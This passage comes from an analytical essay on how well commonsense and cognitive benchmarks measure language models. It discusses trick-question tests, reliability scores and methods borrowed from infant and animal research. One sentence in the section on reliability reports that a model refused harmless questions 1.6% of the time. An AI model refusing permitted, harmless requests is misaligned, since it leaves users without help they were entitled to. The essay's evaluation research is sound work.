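Desai and colleagues also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same scoring format predicted a high correlation between two tests about twice as strongly as having the same label. Campbell and Fiske had warned about such method effects in human tests. The same kind of effect may have raised the correlations in the study of 23 models, which scored every test by log-likelihood.

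Abilities may be harder to tell apart in language models than in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% usually attributed to general intelligence in people. Models differ mainly in how much computation and data went into them, and increasing either tends to improve all abilities at once.

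Models do seem to differ in some more specific ways. When Zhu predicted models' scores on tests of professional work from the rest of the leaderboard, one general index explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. This advantage is fragile, because it disappeared with another type of prediction method. If commonsense benchmarks also measure something specific, its effect may be about this small, and 23 models are too few to detect it reliably.

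### What result would vindicate the benchmarks

Small task sets make some of the weak correlations hard to interpret. CEI has 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and much of the ranking on CEI could be due to chance. Random error weakens correlations. If it caused half of the variation between models on a task, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. Small task sets can't fully explain the weak correlations, though, because Presupposition had the most items and its correlations were still not significant.

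A more serious limitation is that none of the models is newer than 2024. But repeating the study with only the strongest current models would not work well, because their scores on these benchmarks differ too little to predict performance on other tasks.

The eight downstream tasks are themselves tests, short sets of multiple-choice questions that may share many of the benchmarks' faults. Cronbach and Meehl observed that the criterion used to validate a test is sometimes "no more valid than the test". Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may have been easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks most closely. If so, the two best results would be the least informative about everyday use. An imperfect criterion can still be a starting point. The first intelligence tests gained acceptance partly because their scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils,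 though psychologists later trusted the tests more than those opinions.

A convincing study would use a criterion much closer to what people want from a model. For example, models could write advice on practical problems, such as fixing a wobbly table, and social ones, such as apologising to a neighbour. People would judge whether the advice would work without knowing which model wrote it. The study would need about 55 models to have a good chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4, and more if many of them were variants of the same few models.

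The benchmarks would pass if, for unseen model families, adding their scores improved predictions of these judgements that already used model size, release date and a broad set of general tests. Their scores should also predict the judgements better than the scores the same models get when shown only the answer options, since otherwise the improvement could come from artifacts. If PIQA best predicted the judgements of practical advice and Social IQA best predicted those of social advice, that would also support their separate labels. If each predicted both equally well, the results would support a general everyday competence but not the separate labels.

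## Questions that people find easy and models get wrong

Because the strongest models have little left to gain on HellaSwag and similar tests, since 2024 several groups have turned the kind of model failures that critics had picked by hand into fixed test sets. They look for questions that people find trivial, keep the ones that models get wrong, and publish scores as a baseline for later models.

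### Trick questions with an everyday setting

Suppose you need to return a rental car to an agency just across the street. Should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car has to come with you. The short distance is the trap, because it usually makes walking the sensible choice. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 questions of this sort in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. One inspiration was a test in which the company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most recommended walking.

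Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026, with no instructions beyond the question. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning before each answer, scored highest at 80.3%. GPT-4o and its smaller version tied for last at 39.7%. On the category that includes the rental car, the eight models averaged 40%, and both versions of GPT-4o got every answer wrong. A model that picked between walking and driving at random would rarely be wrong every time, so the zeros suggest that the trap worked as intended, although Tang calls the 40% average "near chance".

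BrainBench has no human scores. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people, but some have more than one defensible answer. In one, your boat needs repairs and the dock is 100 metres along the shore. The answer marked correct is to sail there, although the boat may not be fit to sail. In another, your internet connection is down and you are supposed to call the provider instead of googling the problem, but anyone with mobile data could do either. On three of the 100 questions, all eight models were wrong on every attempt. Without human answers, it is hard to tell whether these three are the most effective at exposing model failures or the most flawed.

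The set is also small. With 100 questions, the margin of error around 80% is about 8 points, so the 6-point spread among the four Claude models could easily be chance. Results for single categories are even less reliable. Tang reports that extended reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on naive physics by 26.7 points and takes this as a sign of overthinking. The paper lists ten attempts per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. With three attempts, a category of five questions has 15 answers, so a 26.7-point drop amounts to four answers.

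SimpleBench, an older test from 2024, does have a human score. Its questions cover space and time, social situations, and "linguistic adversarial robustness", its makers' term for trick questions. The test has 213 questions with six options each, and the published score is the average of five runs, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Guessing would get 16.7%. GPT-4o got 17.8% and GPT-4o mini got 10.7%, so the smaller model chose wrong options more often than guessing would.

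The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people, all native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company. The resulting 225 answers give a margin of error of about 5 points, even before accounting for differences between people.

### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

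Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe a larger test that Google released in November 2026, with much more checking of the questions:

1. They gathered widely shared examples of elementary mistakes by models and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, ordering a list or noticing that something never happened.
2. They wrote new questions for each skill. To survive, a question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to judge it simple, solvable without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. This left 321 questions.
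3. For each question they wrote four close variants, which changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. Every variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of seven. They completed 315 families of five.
4. Four people answered each original question without calculators, web search or other tools. If fewer than three got it right, the whole family went.
5. Reviewers removed another 115 families for ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family.

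The result is 136 families of four questions each, 544 in total. The reviewers had judged all 315 original questions simple, but for 20% of them, at least two of the four people in the human check answered wrong. BrainBench has no such check, so some of its questions may also be harder for people than they seem.

Kelly and colleagues then had 18 models answer every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that made it into the final set. The best current models are probably more accurate than a typical person working without tools, even though these questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them and most of these people had not.

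The headline measure is stricter. It estimates how often a model would be right on four out of four attempts at all four questions in a family, which makes 16 answers. If a model got a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

and the family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. With one wrong answer out of six, a question scores 5/15, or a third. A single slip in 24 answers therefore takes a family from 100% to 33%. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

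### Why accuracy and consistency come apart

Suppose a model gives the right answer 97% of the time. If every answer is an independent draw, it will get five in a row right about 86% of the time:

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86.$$

But if a model always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the rest right, asking each question five times gives the same result as asking once, and consistency stays at 97%. The two models have the same accuracy, but users of the first could get a wrong answer to any question, while users of the second would get wrong answers only to the same few.

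The results from Humanity's First Exam make it possible to tell which pattern is closer to the truth. The five best models average 96.9% on a single try. The table compares what they actually scored with what three simple patterns would produce from that figure:

| Pattern | Same question right four times out of four | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is an independent draw | 88% | 60% |
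| Certain questions always fail, scattered across families | 97% | 88% |
| Certain families always fail as a whole | 97% | 97% |
| **Measured average of the five best models** | **95.5%** | **85.8%** |

The best models mostly fail on particular questions, which they get wrong nearly every time. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to be right on all four tries. But failing one question only weakly predicts failing the other three in its family of closely related questions. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six attempts.

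Weaker models are less consistent. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 75% on a single try and 61% when it had to be right on all four tries. If the tries had been independent, the second score would have been 31%, so questions it gets wrong every time also account for much of its failure. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family scores, averaged over all 18 models, to questions a model never got right and half to questions it got right only some of the time.

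BrainBench has the same pattern. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors on it were repeatable, although Tang takes the gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign of "stochastic reasoning". The model answered 74% of the questions correctly on all three attempts, whereas it would have done so on only 52% if the attempts had been independent.

Asking the best models the same question again, or taking a majority vote over several attempts, will rarely fix these errors. Changing the question slightly often helps, but as Marcus and Davis said of GPT-3, nobody knows in advance which version will work. Switching to another company's model may not help, because different models tend to fail on the same variant of a question. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers.

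Many models would also get the same question wrong if the question itself were faulty. That family of spatial questions passed a manual check, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers, it judged only 3% of them possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all answers. But GPT-6.2 Astra got only 2.2% of its answers wrong, so doubtful questions could still account for a noticeable share of its errors.

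### Common sense, trick wording, perception or reliability

Only four of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam belong to its category for commonsense and physical reasoning. More than half of the questions come with an image. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. If a model answers five instead of four, the cause is probably not a lack of knowledge about steam.

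Language models labelled the causes of the errors and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model agreed with the first on the cause in 84% of cases. The effect of extra reasoning supports this diagnosis. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. If it had seen the mugs correctly but reasoned badly about them, longer reasoning should have raised its vision score more.

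Across 19 skills, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so people tended to do worse on the skills where models did better. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy. These tests are therefore good for finding differences between people and models, but a difference in visual perception is weak evidence about common sense.

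About 8% of the wrong answers are more relevant to common sense, because the model either answered the familiar version of an altered question, such as a well-known riddle with its key condition changed, or accepted a false premise. BrainBench consists largely of questions that invite these errors. Tang's explanation is that models know a car has to be at the car wash but fail to use that knowledge when the wording suggests a different answer. This is plausible, but Tang did not check it by asking the same models directly where the car needs to be.

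The wording may also mislead because hardly anyone returning a rental car would really ask whether to walk, so the question suggests that there is something to decide. A listener who assumes the speaker is sensible might look for a reading in which walking is possible, perhaps because the car is already at the agency. People who recognise a trick question stop making that assumption. SimpleBench partly warns the model by telling it that it always picks "the most realistic answer", while BrainBench gives no such hint. These scores therefore partly measure whether the model identifies the question as a puzzle.

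People fall for false premises too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. We wouldn't conclude that those three lack common sense, so we shouldn't conclude it about a model just because it makes the same mistake.

Reliability matters in itself, but a reliability score also reflects faults unrelated to reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Users can reasonably be annoyed when a model refuses a harmless question, but the refusal does not show that the model would have answered incorrectly.

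### Selection on failure and the makers' reply

Critics object that choosing questions that models have failed guarantees low first scores on such tests, as it did with Marcus and Davis's screened GPT-3 prompts. Kelly and colleagues accept that their questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". Their selection rule was fairly mild, since a question needed only one failure by one model. Of the 18 models they evaluated, 16 came out after the questions were collected, so selection did not directly lower those models' scores. But it still favoured the kinds of question that language models get wrong, and the newer models may share many of their predecessors' weaknesses.

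Comparing SimpleBench with a test built differently gives some idea of how much the choice of questions matters. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) used cases from a detective board game written for people. Models read the evidence in stages and answered open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, they rose from the lower quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. In November of that year, the best model on SimpleBench was still 7 points below the human average. The two tests involve different people and somewhat different skills, so the contrast is only suggestive. But judging by SimpleBench alone would have given a much lower estimate of how models compare with people at everyday reasoning.

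The makers reply that ordinary averages hide a model's worst behaviour. People who give a model a task need to know whether it will fail on something easy, and a test it answers perfectly can't show this. The pattern of errors partly supports their argument. Failures are scattered across questions, so a process that has to answer 20 different questions, each with a 97% chance of success, will finish without an error only about 54% of the time. Average accuracy in everyday use may be well above 97%, but even at 99.5% the process would fail about one time in ten.

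The stricter family score adds less information than it appears to. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the family score. If the four questions in a family were unrelated and repeated tries never changed the result, each model's family score would be its single-try accuracy raised to the fourth power, and the gap would already be 22 points. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from the same difference in accuracy, which the family score magnifies when accuracies are high.

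A family score of 86% does not show that people are more reliable, because Kelly and colleagues did not test anyone on the variants or on repeats. If people's errors were independent from question to question, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all four different questions right about 68% of the time, even without repeats.

### How quickly models caught up

SimpleBench has the longest record of scores:

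| Date | Leading model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Average of nine people | 83.7% |

The November 2025 figure comes from the SimpleBench leaderboard, the June 2026 figure from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the September figure from Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Both September leaders score above the human average, but by less than that average's margin of error. By 21 November 2026, SimpleBench's makers had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the benchmark's subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

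Humanity's First Exam stayed hard for even less time. Kelly and colleagues began selecting questions in May 2026 with models that included GPT-5.5, which scored 84.5% on a single try. When they published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. Part of that gain comes from the selection, because they used GPT-5.5 but not GPT-6.2 Astra to choose the questions. BrainBench's 80.3% dates from March 2026 and reflects models that are now several versions old, so it doesn't show the limit of current AI.

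Benchmark makers can respond by finding new failures. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in July, is another such collection, with tasks like drawing a dog with five legs. Google launched its own test together with a three-week contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly and colleagues want such tests to be refreshed continually. That would keep them useful for finding faults, but each new edition would again start with questions that current models fail. Models could therefore score low on next year's edition even if people met far fewer mistakes in ordinary use. To measure that improvement, evaluators would have to keep running the old editions as well, or draw questions from what people ask models.

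## What a cognitive evaluation needs: coverage, controls and evidence of method

Collecting new failures, or sampling what people ask models, can show how often a model goes wrong, but neither is enough to show that it has a cognitive ability, such as understanding how containers work. Such a claim covers situations that no test includes, so it needs evidence about why a model succeeds as well as how often. Psychologists who study infants and animals have worked on this problem for over a century, because their subjects can't explain what they are doing. Several researchers now want to apply the same methods to AI.

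### Coverage

To judge whether a test covers common sense, evaluators need a list of what common sense includes. In *Designing a strong test for measuring true common-sense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual question-answering benchmarks are too narrow and that evaluators should base more comprehensive tests on a theory of common sense. They point to Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs's theory, which divides common sense into 48 areas. With such a list, evaluators can count a benchmark's items in each area and see which areas have none.

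Covering 48 areas would take about 11,800 items, fewer than the roughly 70,000 in HellaSwag. This assumes that a model is right about 80% of the time and that the margin of error is 5 points, which requires about 246 items per area. The harder part is writing items specifically for each area, instead of collecting whatever a convenient source provides.

A list of areas doesn't settle how much each should count. Evaluators can largely avoid that question by reporting a score for each area instead of one average. The theory may also cover some areas more fully than others. Gordon and Hobbs's 2017 book, *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, is mainly about how people think about minds, so a test that followed it closely might include little about household objects such as carpets and vacuum cleaners.

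*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Common sense is not one of the ten. Predicting what Alex will want to do after spilling her food would probably involve memory, reasoning and social cognition.

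They want tasks that each target a specific ability, stay private, vary in format and difficulty, and are checked independently. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what share of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

This would be a much better human baseline than most commonsense tests have. SimpleBench's human score comes from nine people. If a model beat about half of a group that small, the margin of error on that share would be roughly 33 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a group of 400. The proposal has not yet been carried out, and its example profiles describe invented systems.

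Developers' own tests fall far short of this coverage. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, sorted the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released three leading models in late 2025. Nearly all tested abilities in which AI had already made some progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. One of the two clear exceptions tested social reasoning through conversations with customers. The count is approximate because a language model did the sorting.

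But human categories may not suit machines. Burnell and colleagues themselves think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and that AI systems probably have processes that people lack. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from inside a model. Its 1,600 generated puzzles each show three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 concepts that people find natural, such as "inside and outside".

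They then compared the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, after it had read the examples. If the model grouped puzzles by human concepts, two puzzles about inside and outside should produce more similar states than two puzzles about different concepts. In the layer with the clearest grouping, this was true in 64.5% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The figure was higher, 73.4%, for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. So the human concepts left some trace, but the operations were a better guide to how the model grouped the puzzles. (Nobody has made the same measurement on people, who might also group the puzzles partly by operation.)

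A list based on human categories is still useful, because people want to know whether a model can deal with containers or feelings, however it represents them. But examiners can't assume, as they do with people, that a model able to answer a few questions about containers could answer others, especially if it doesn't represent containers as a single category. To meet the standard of coverage, a benchmark's developers would need to publish their list of areas, include enough varied items in each, and report model and human scores for each area.

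### Testing rival explanations

Broad coverage does not rule out the possibility that a model gets its answers some other way. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2026), Mitchell sets out six principles, mostly drawn from research on infants and animals:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
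3. Vary the test items to see whether success is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanisms behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse errors, and welcome negative results.

She considers the second perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse that many experts in Germany believed could do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and could apparently also read a clock and recognise playing cards. Observers suspected that his trainer was secretly signalling to him, but Hans still answered correctly when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

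The psychologist Oscar Pfungst tested another explanation and published his findings in 1907. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, and also when the questioner didn't know the answer. He stopped tapping when he saw slight changes of expression, which questioners made without realising it. Hans could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to keep it still.

A control condition only tests the rival explanation it was designed for. Sending Clever Hans's trainer away was a good control for fraud, but it could not reveal a cue that every questioner gave. Similarly, the choice-only test gives a model the answer choices without the question, so it can't detect word association between a question and its answer.

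Mitchell's second example shows how long it can take to find the right control. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet show in which a circle with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one episode a helper pushed it up, and in another a hinderer pushed it down. Afterwards, infants as young as six months nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

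In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, but never bounced in the hinderer episode. Perhaps the infants just liked the bouncing. Scarf's group varied when the circle bounced so that the two explanations predicted different choices:

| When the circle bounced | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | What infants chose |
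|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The original study had used only the condition in the top row, where both explanations predict the same choice. Testing more infants in that condition would have made the result more precise but would not have helped decide between the explanations. A benchmark has the same problem if a model could get every item right using either common sense or a shortcut.

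In 2015 Kiley Hamlin, the first author of the original paper, reported experiments suggesting that infants in Scarf's version might not have recognised that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper. That counts strongly against the original claim but does not prove that bouncing explained the earlier results.

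An evaluation would meet this standard if its makers named the main rival explanations in advance and included, for each, a condition where it predicts a different result than the ability they want to measure would produce. The twin sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge did this for some simple rival explanations. Most later commonsense benchmarks left it to critics.

### Varying the items

Animal studies also show why one kind of item is rarely enough. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2024) describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen, with more than 90% accuracy. Control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate responses to particular combinations of pictures rather than the rule "choose the same picture". In another study, pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorised them, while pigeons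 trained with up to 768 learned a general rule.

Mondorf and colleagues found a similar effect in a very small neural network that they trained on their grid puzzles. When it learned from three examples per puzzle, it got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%. They suspect that with only three examples it picked up partial rules or shortcuts.

Using ten test grids per puzzle also showed how uneven the larger models were. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%. Someone who saw it solve a single grid would often have overestimated its grasp of the rule. But Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on these puzzles, so we can't tell how far short of human consistency 23% is.

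In 2023 a group of psychologists reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. One test used letter puzzles, such as working out how *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. The answer is *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. GPT-3 might have understood the analogy, or it might have relied on having often seen the alphabet in its usual order.

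Martha Lewis and Mitchell separated these explanations by changing the alphabet. Some of their puzzles used an alphabet with a few letters moved, and others replaced letters with symbols. For example, if *x* and *t* are swapped, the letter after *s* is *x* and the answer becomes *pqrx*. People solved these versions about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. This is good evidence that the first result overstated how general the models' ability was. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns GPT-3 and its early successors.

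Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o scored 97% when the items were animals in their real order of size, 92% when they were random strings of characters, and 78% when they were animals in the reverse of their real order. The lower score for the reversed order suggests that what the model had learned about animals interfered with its use of the premises.

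The hardest version did not state the order of the words. GPT-4o was shown pairs of unrelated words, chose one word from each pair and was told whether the choice was right. In the pairs AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FG, the first word was always right. Each word from B to F was therefore right in one pair and wrong in another, so counting how often it had been right would not help. GPT-4o learned these pairs quickly but scored 40%, roughly chance, on new pairs such as B and F.

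Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The results don't support so broad a conclusion. The last version also required GPT-4o to discover from feedback that the words had an order, which it may have had no reason to look for. The study also doesn't include people doing the same task in the same format. The result with the reversed animals is clearer evidence, because only the order of the list changed.

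Evaluators should test each ability with several kinds of item and check that people score about the same on each kind. Otherwise, a drop in a model's score from one kind to another may only mean that the second kind is harder for everyone.

### Asking how a model reached its answer

Mitchell's group has made the fullest attempt to examine how models reach right answers. Its work concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles like those already described. François Chollet created ARC to test reasoning with basic concepts that people acquire early, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on 100 ARC puzzles, and many people took this as a sign of humanlike reasoning.

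*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested that interpretation with ConceptARC, an easier set in which each puzzle focuses on one concept. The researchers gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the same 480 tasks and asked for both the finished grid and a description of the rule in words. The models saw each grid as rows of digits that stood for colours. The human answers used for comparison came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures.

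The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, or unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary labels, and Gemini's grid was wrong.

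The last three columns of this table cover only the tasks where the finished grid was right:

| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

Mitchell summarises the result as about 70% for the models and about 90% for people. The human figure leaves out the 18.8% of cases in which a person's rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If the person had misunderstood the puzzle in all of those cases, the human figure would be 74%, barely above o3's and below Claude's. That is unlikely, since someone who got the grid right may not have bothered to explain it, but the omission makes the size of the gap uncertain.

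The comparison also favoured people because only the models saw digits and could be misled by them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but say they are disputing earlier claims about humanlike reasoning that relied on scores from this same format. Their evidence on that narrower point is strong. More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that missed the concept, yet these were all counted as successes in the ordinary score.

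Some of the sorting was a matter of judgement. Four people who independently classified 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time on average. One of Gemini's rules for a puzzle about inside and outside was to change magenta cells to black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers say this uses local connections as a proxy for containment. But an area that can't reach the edge is closed in, which is close to what "inside" means for a flat shape, so a mathematician might give the same rule.

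It is also unclear whether the stated rules reflect the process that produced the grids. Beger and colleagues found that the rule described the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, including many where the grid was wrong. This makes it less likely that the models were inventing plausible explanations unrelated to their answers. But a model could still have reached the grid in some other way and then found a rule to fit it, as people often do when they explain their choices.

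Later work from the same group checks whether a model can use a rule it has stated. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides the usual finished grid, they tested five other uses of each rule, each in a separate session:

- writing the rule as a computer program
- judging whether new examples follow it
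- making up an example
- repairing a faulty example
- working backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models got the usual grid right on 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but they passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop occurs because five tests give more chances to fail than one. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and compared five different tests with five repeats of one test. The different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time and the repeats 20.2%. Without the test that involved making up examples, where results varied a lot between repeats, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. The evidence that different tests reveal more failures than repeats is therefore fairly weak.

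The study also found that models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another session. In the headline result, the program agreed with these wrong answers only 21% of the time. This low rate is not very surprising, because a correct program will rarely agree with a wrong answer. But these cases do show that a model can state a rule correctly and still not follow it elsewhere.

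Changing a model's internal state would provide more direct evidence. If researchers could find the part of the state that represents "inside", switch it to "outside" and see the answer change accordingly, they would have good reason to think the model was using the concept. Mondorf and colleagues suggest such experiments but have not done them. Outsiders cannot run them when a developer keeps the model's internals secret.

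Burnell and colleagues don't treat evidence of method as necessary, and deliberately define their faculties by what a system can accomplish, not how. This is reasonable if the tests sample the situations people care about. Evidence of method matters more when people use a score to predict behaviour in new situations. For example, changing the colour numbers will break a rule based on them, but not a rule about top and bottom.

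### Learning from errors

A model's wrong answers can reveal more about its method than its right ones. *Embers of Autoregression*, a study that Mitchell cites, found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely string of text than when an equivalent task had a more likely answer. This would be hard to explain if GPT-4 had applied the same procedure each time, but it would be expected of a system trained to predict text.

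Errors can also show that a test is measuring something other than the intended ability. In the ConceptARC study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% without programming tools, but 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%, while on counting puzzles o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. Cleanup puzzles require reproducing most of a large grid, whereas the answer to a counting puzzle is usually short, so Beger and colleagues suspect that long outputs caused much of the difficulty. Evaluators could check this by asking only for the cells that change.

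An evaluation meets this standard if its makers publish the individual answers, sort the errors by likely cause and then test the most important causes. Mitchell also wants journals and conferences to value negative results and replications. She says AI reviewers tend to dismiss such work as incremental, but replication eventually undermined the claim about infants.

### How the proposals compare

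Mitchell's principles summarise and add to several earlier proposals. *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) draws on research with children. In a thread the same year, Frank said that researchers have to treat chatbots as "non-human subjects", partly because outsiders can't reproduce their answers exactly. Anna Ivanova's proposal is the most like a checklist. Her preprint, *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), lists do's and don'ts and leaves aside whether a machine can have mental capacities. The final article appeared in 2025 and contains 14 methodological considerations, according to Georgia Tech, where she works.

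Rane and colleagues base their five principles on animal research. Four closely match Mitchell's principles on controls, varied items, mechanisms and errors, and the fifth is to avoid putting the subject at an unfair disadvantage. Rane and colleagues also suggest a useful way to word results. Biologists say that adult meerkats "functionally" teach their young to hunt, because the adults bring them injured prey, without claiming that the adults know what the young have yet to learn. Similarly, researchers could say that a model that passes a behavioural test has a "functional" understanding of something until there is evidence of how it passes.

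### A test of whether a model understands containment

The following design applies these standards to one narrow claim, that a model understands containment. This claim is too vague to test, so the design tests whether a model reading short English stories can work out the everyday consequences of one thing being inside another about as reliably as an adult can.

For coverage, the test would have five parts, one for each of these consequences:

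- The contents move when the container moves.
- An object has to be small enough to fit.
- Contents can escape through a hole or an open top.
- If a ring is in a box and the box is in a bag, the ring is in the bag.
- Someone has to open a closed container to see or reach what is inside.

Other researchers might add to this list, but they could see exactly what it includes.

Each part would have 100 families of four stories. In one family about movement, the basic story is that Omar puts a marble in a mug on the desk and then carries the mug to the garden. The question is whether the marble is now on the desk or in the garden. The other three versions separate understanding from simpler strategies:

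| Version | Right answer | Choose the place named last | Choose where the mug went | Treat anything "in" the mug as moving with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in the mug | Garden | Garden | Garden | Garden |
| Marble beside the mug | Desk | Garden | Garden | Desk |
| Omar takes the mug, with the marble in it, to the garden from the desk | Garden | Desk | Garden | Garden |
| Marble in a mug with no bottom, which Omar lifts off the desk | Desk | Garden | Garden | Garden |

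All three strategies succeed on the basic story, so a test made only of such stories could not detect them. Each strategy fails on at least one of the other three versions. A model would get credit for a family only if it answered all four versions correctly, which would happen about 6% of the time by random guessing.

The families would differ in their objects, names, places and length. Some would use unusual containers, such as an upturned hat or a hollow log, or an invented word that the story defines. A program could generate a fresh set of stories from templates for each new model, which would greatly reduce the risk of contamination. People would still have to check the stories, since Mondorf and colleagues found and corrected faults in 6.2% of their generated puzzles.

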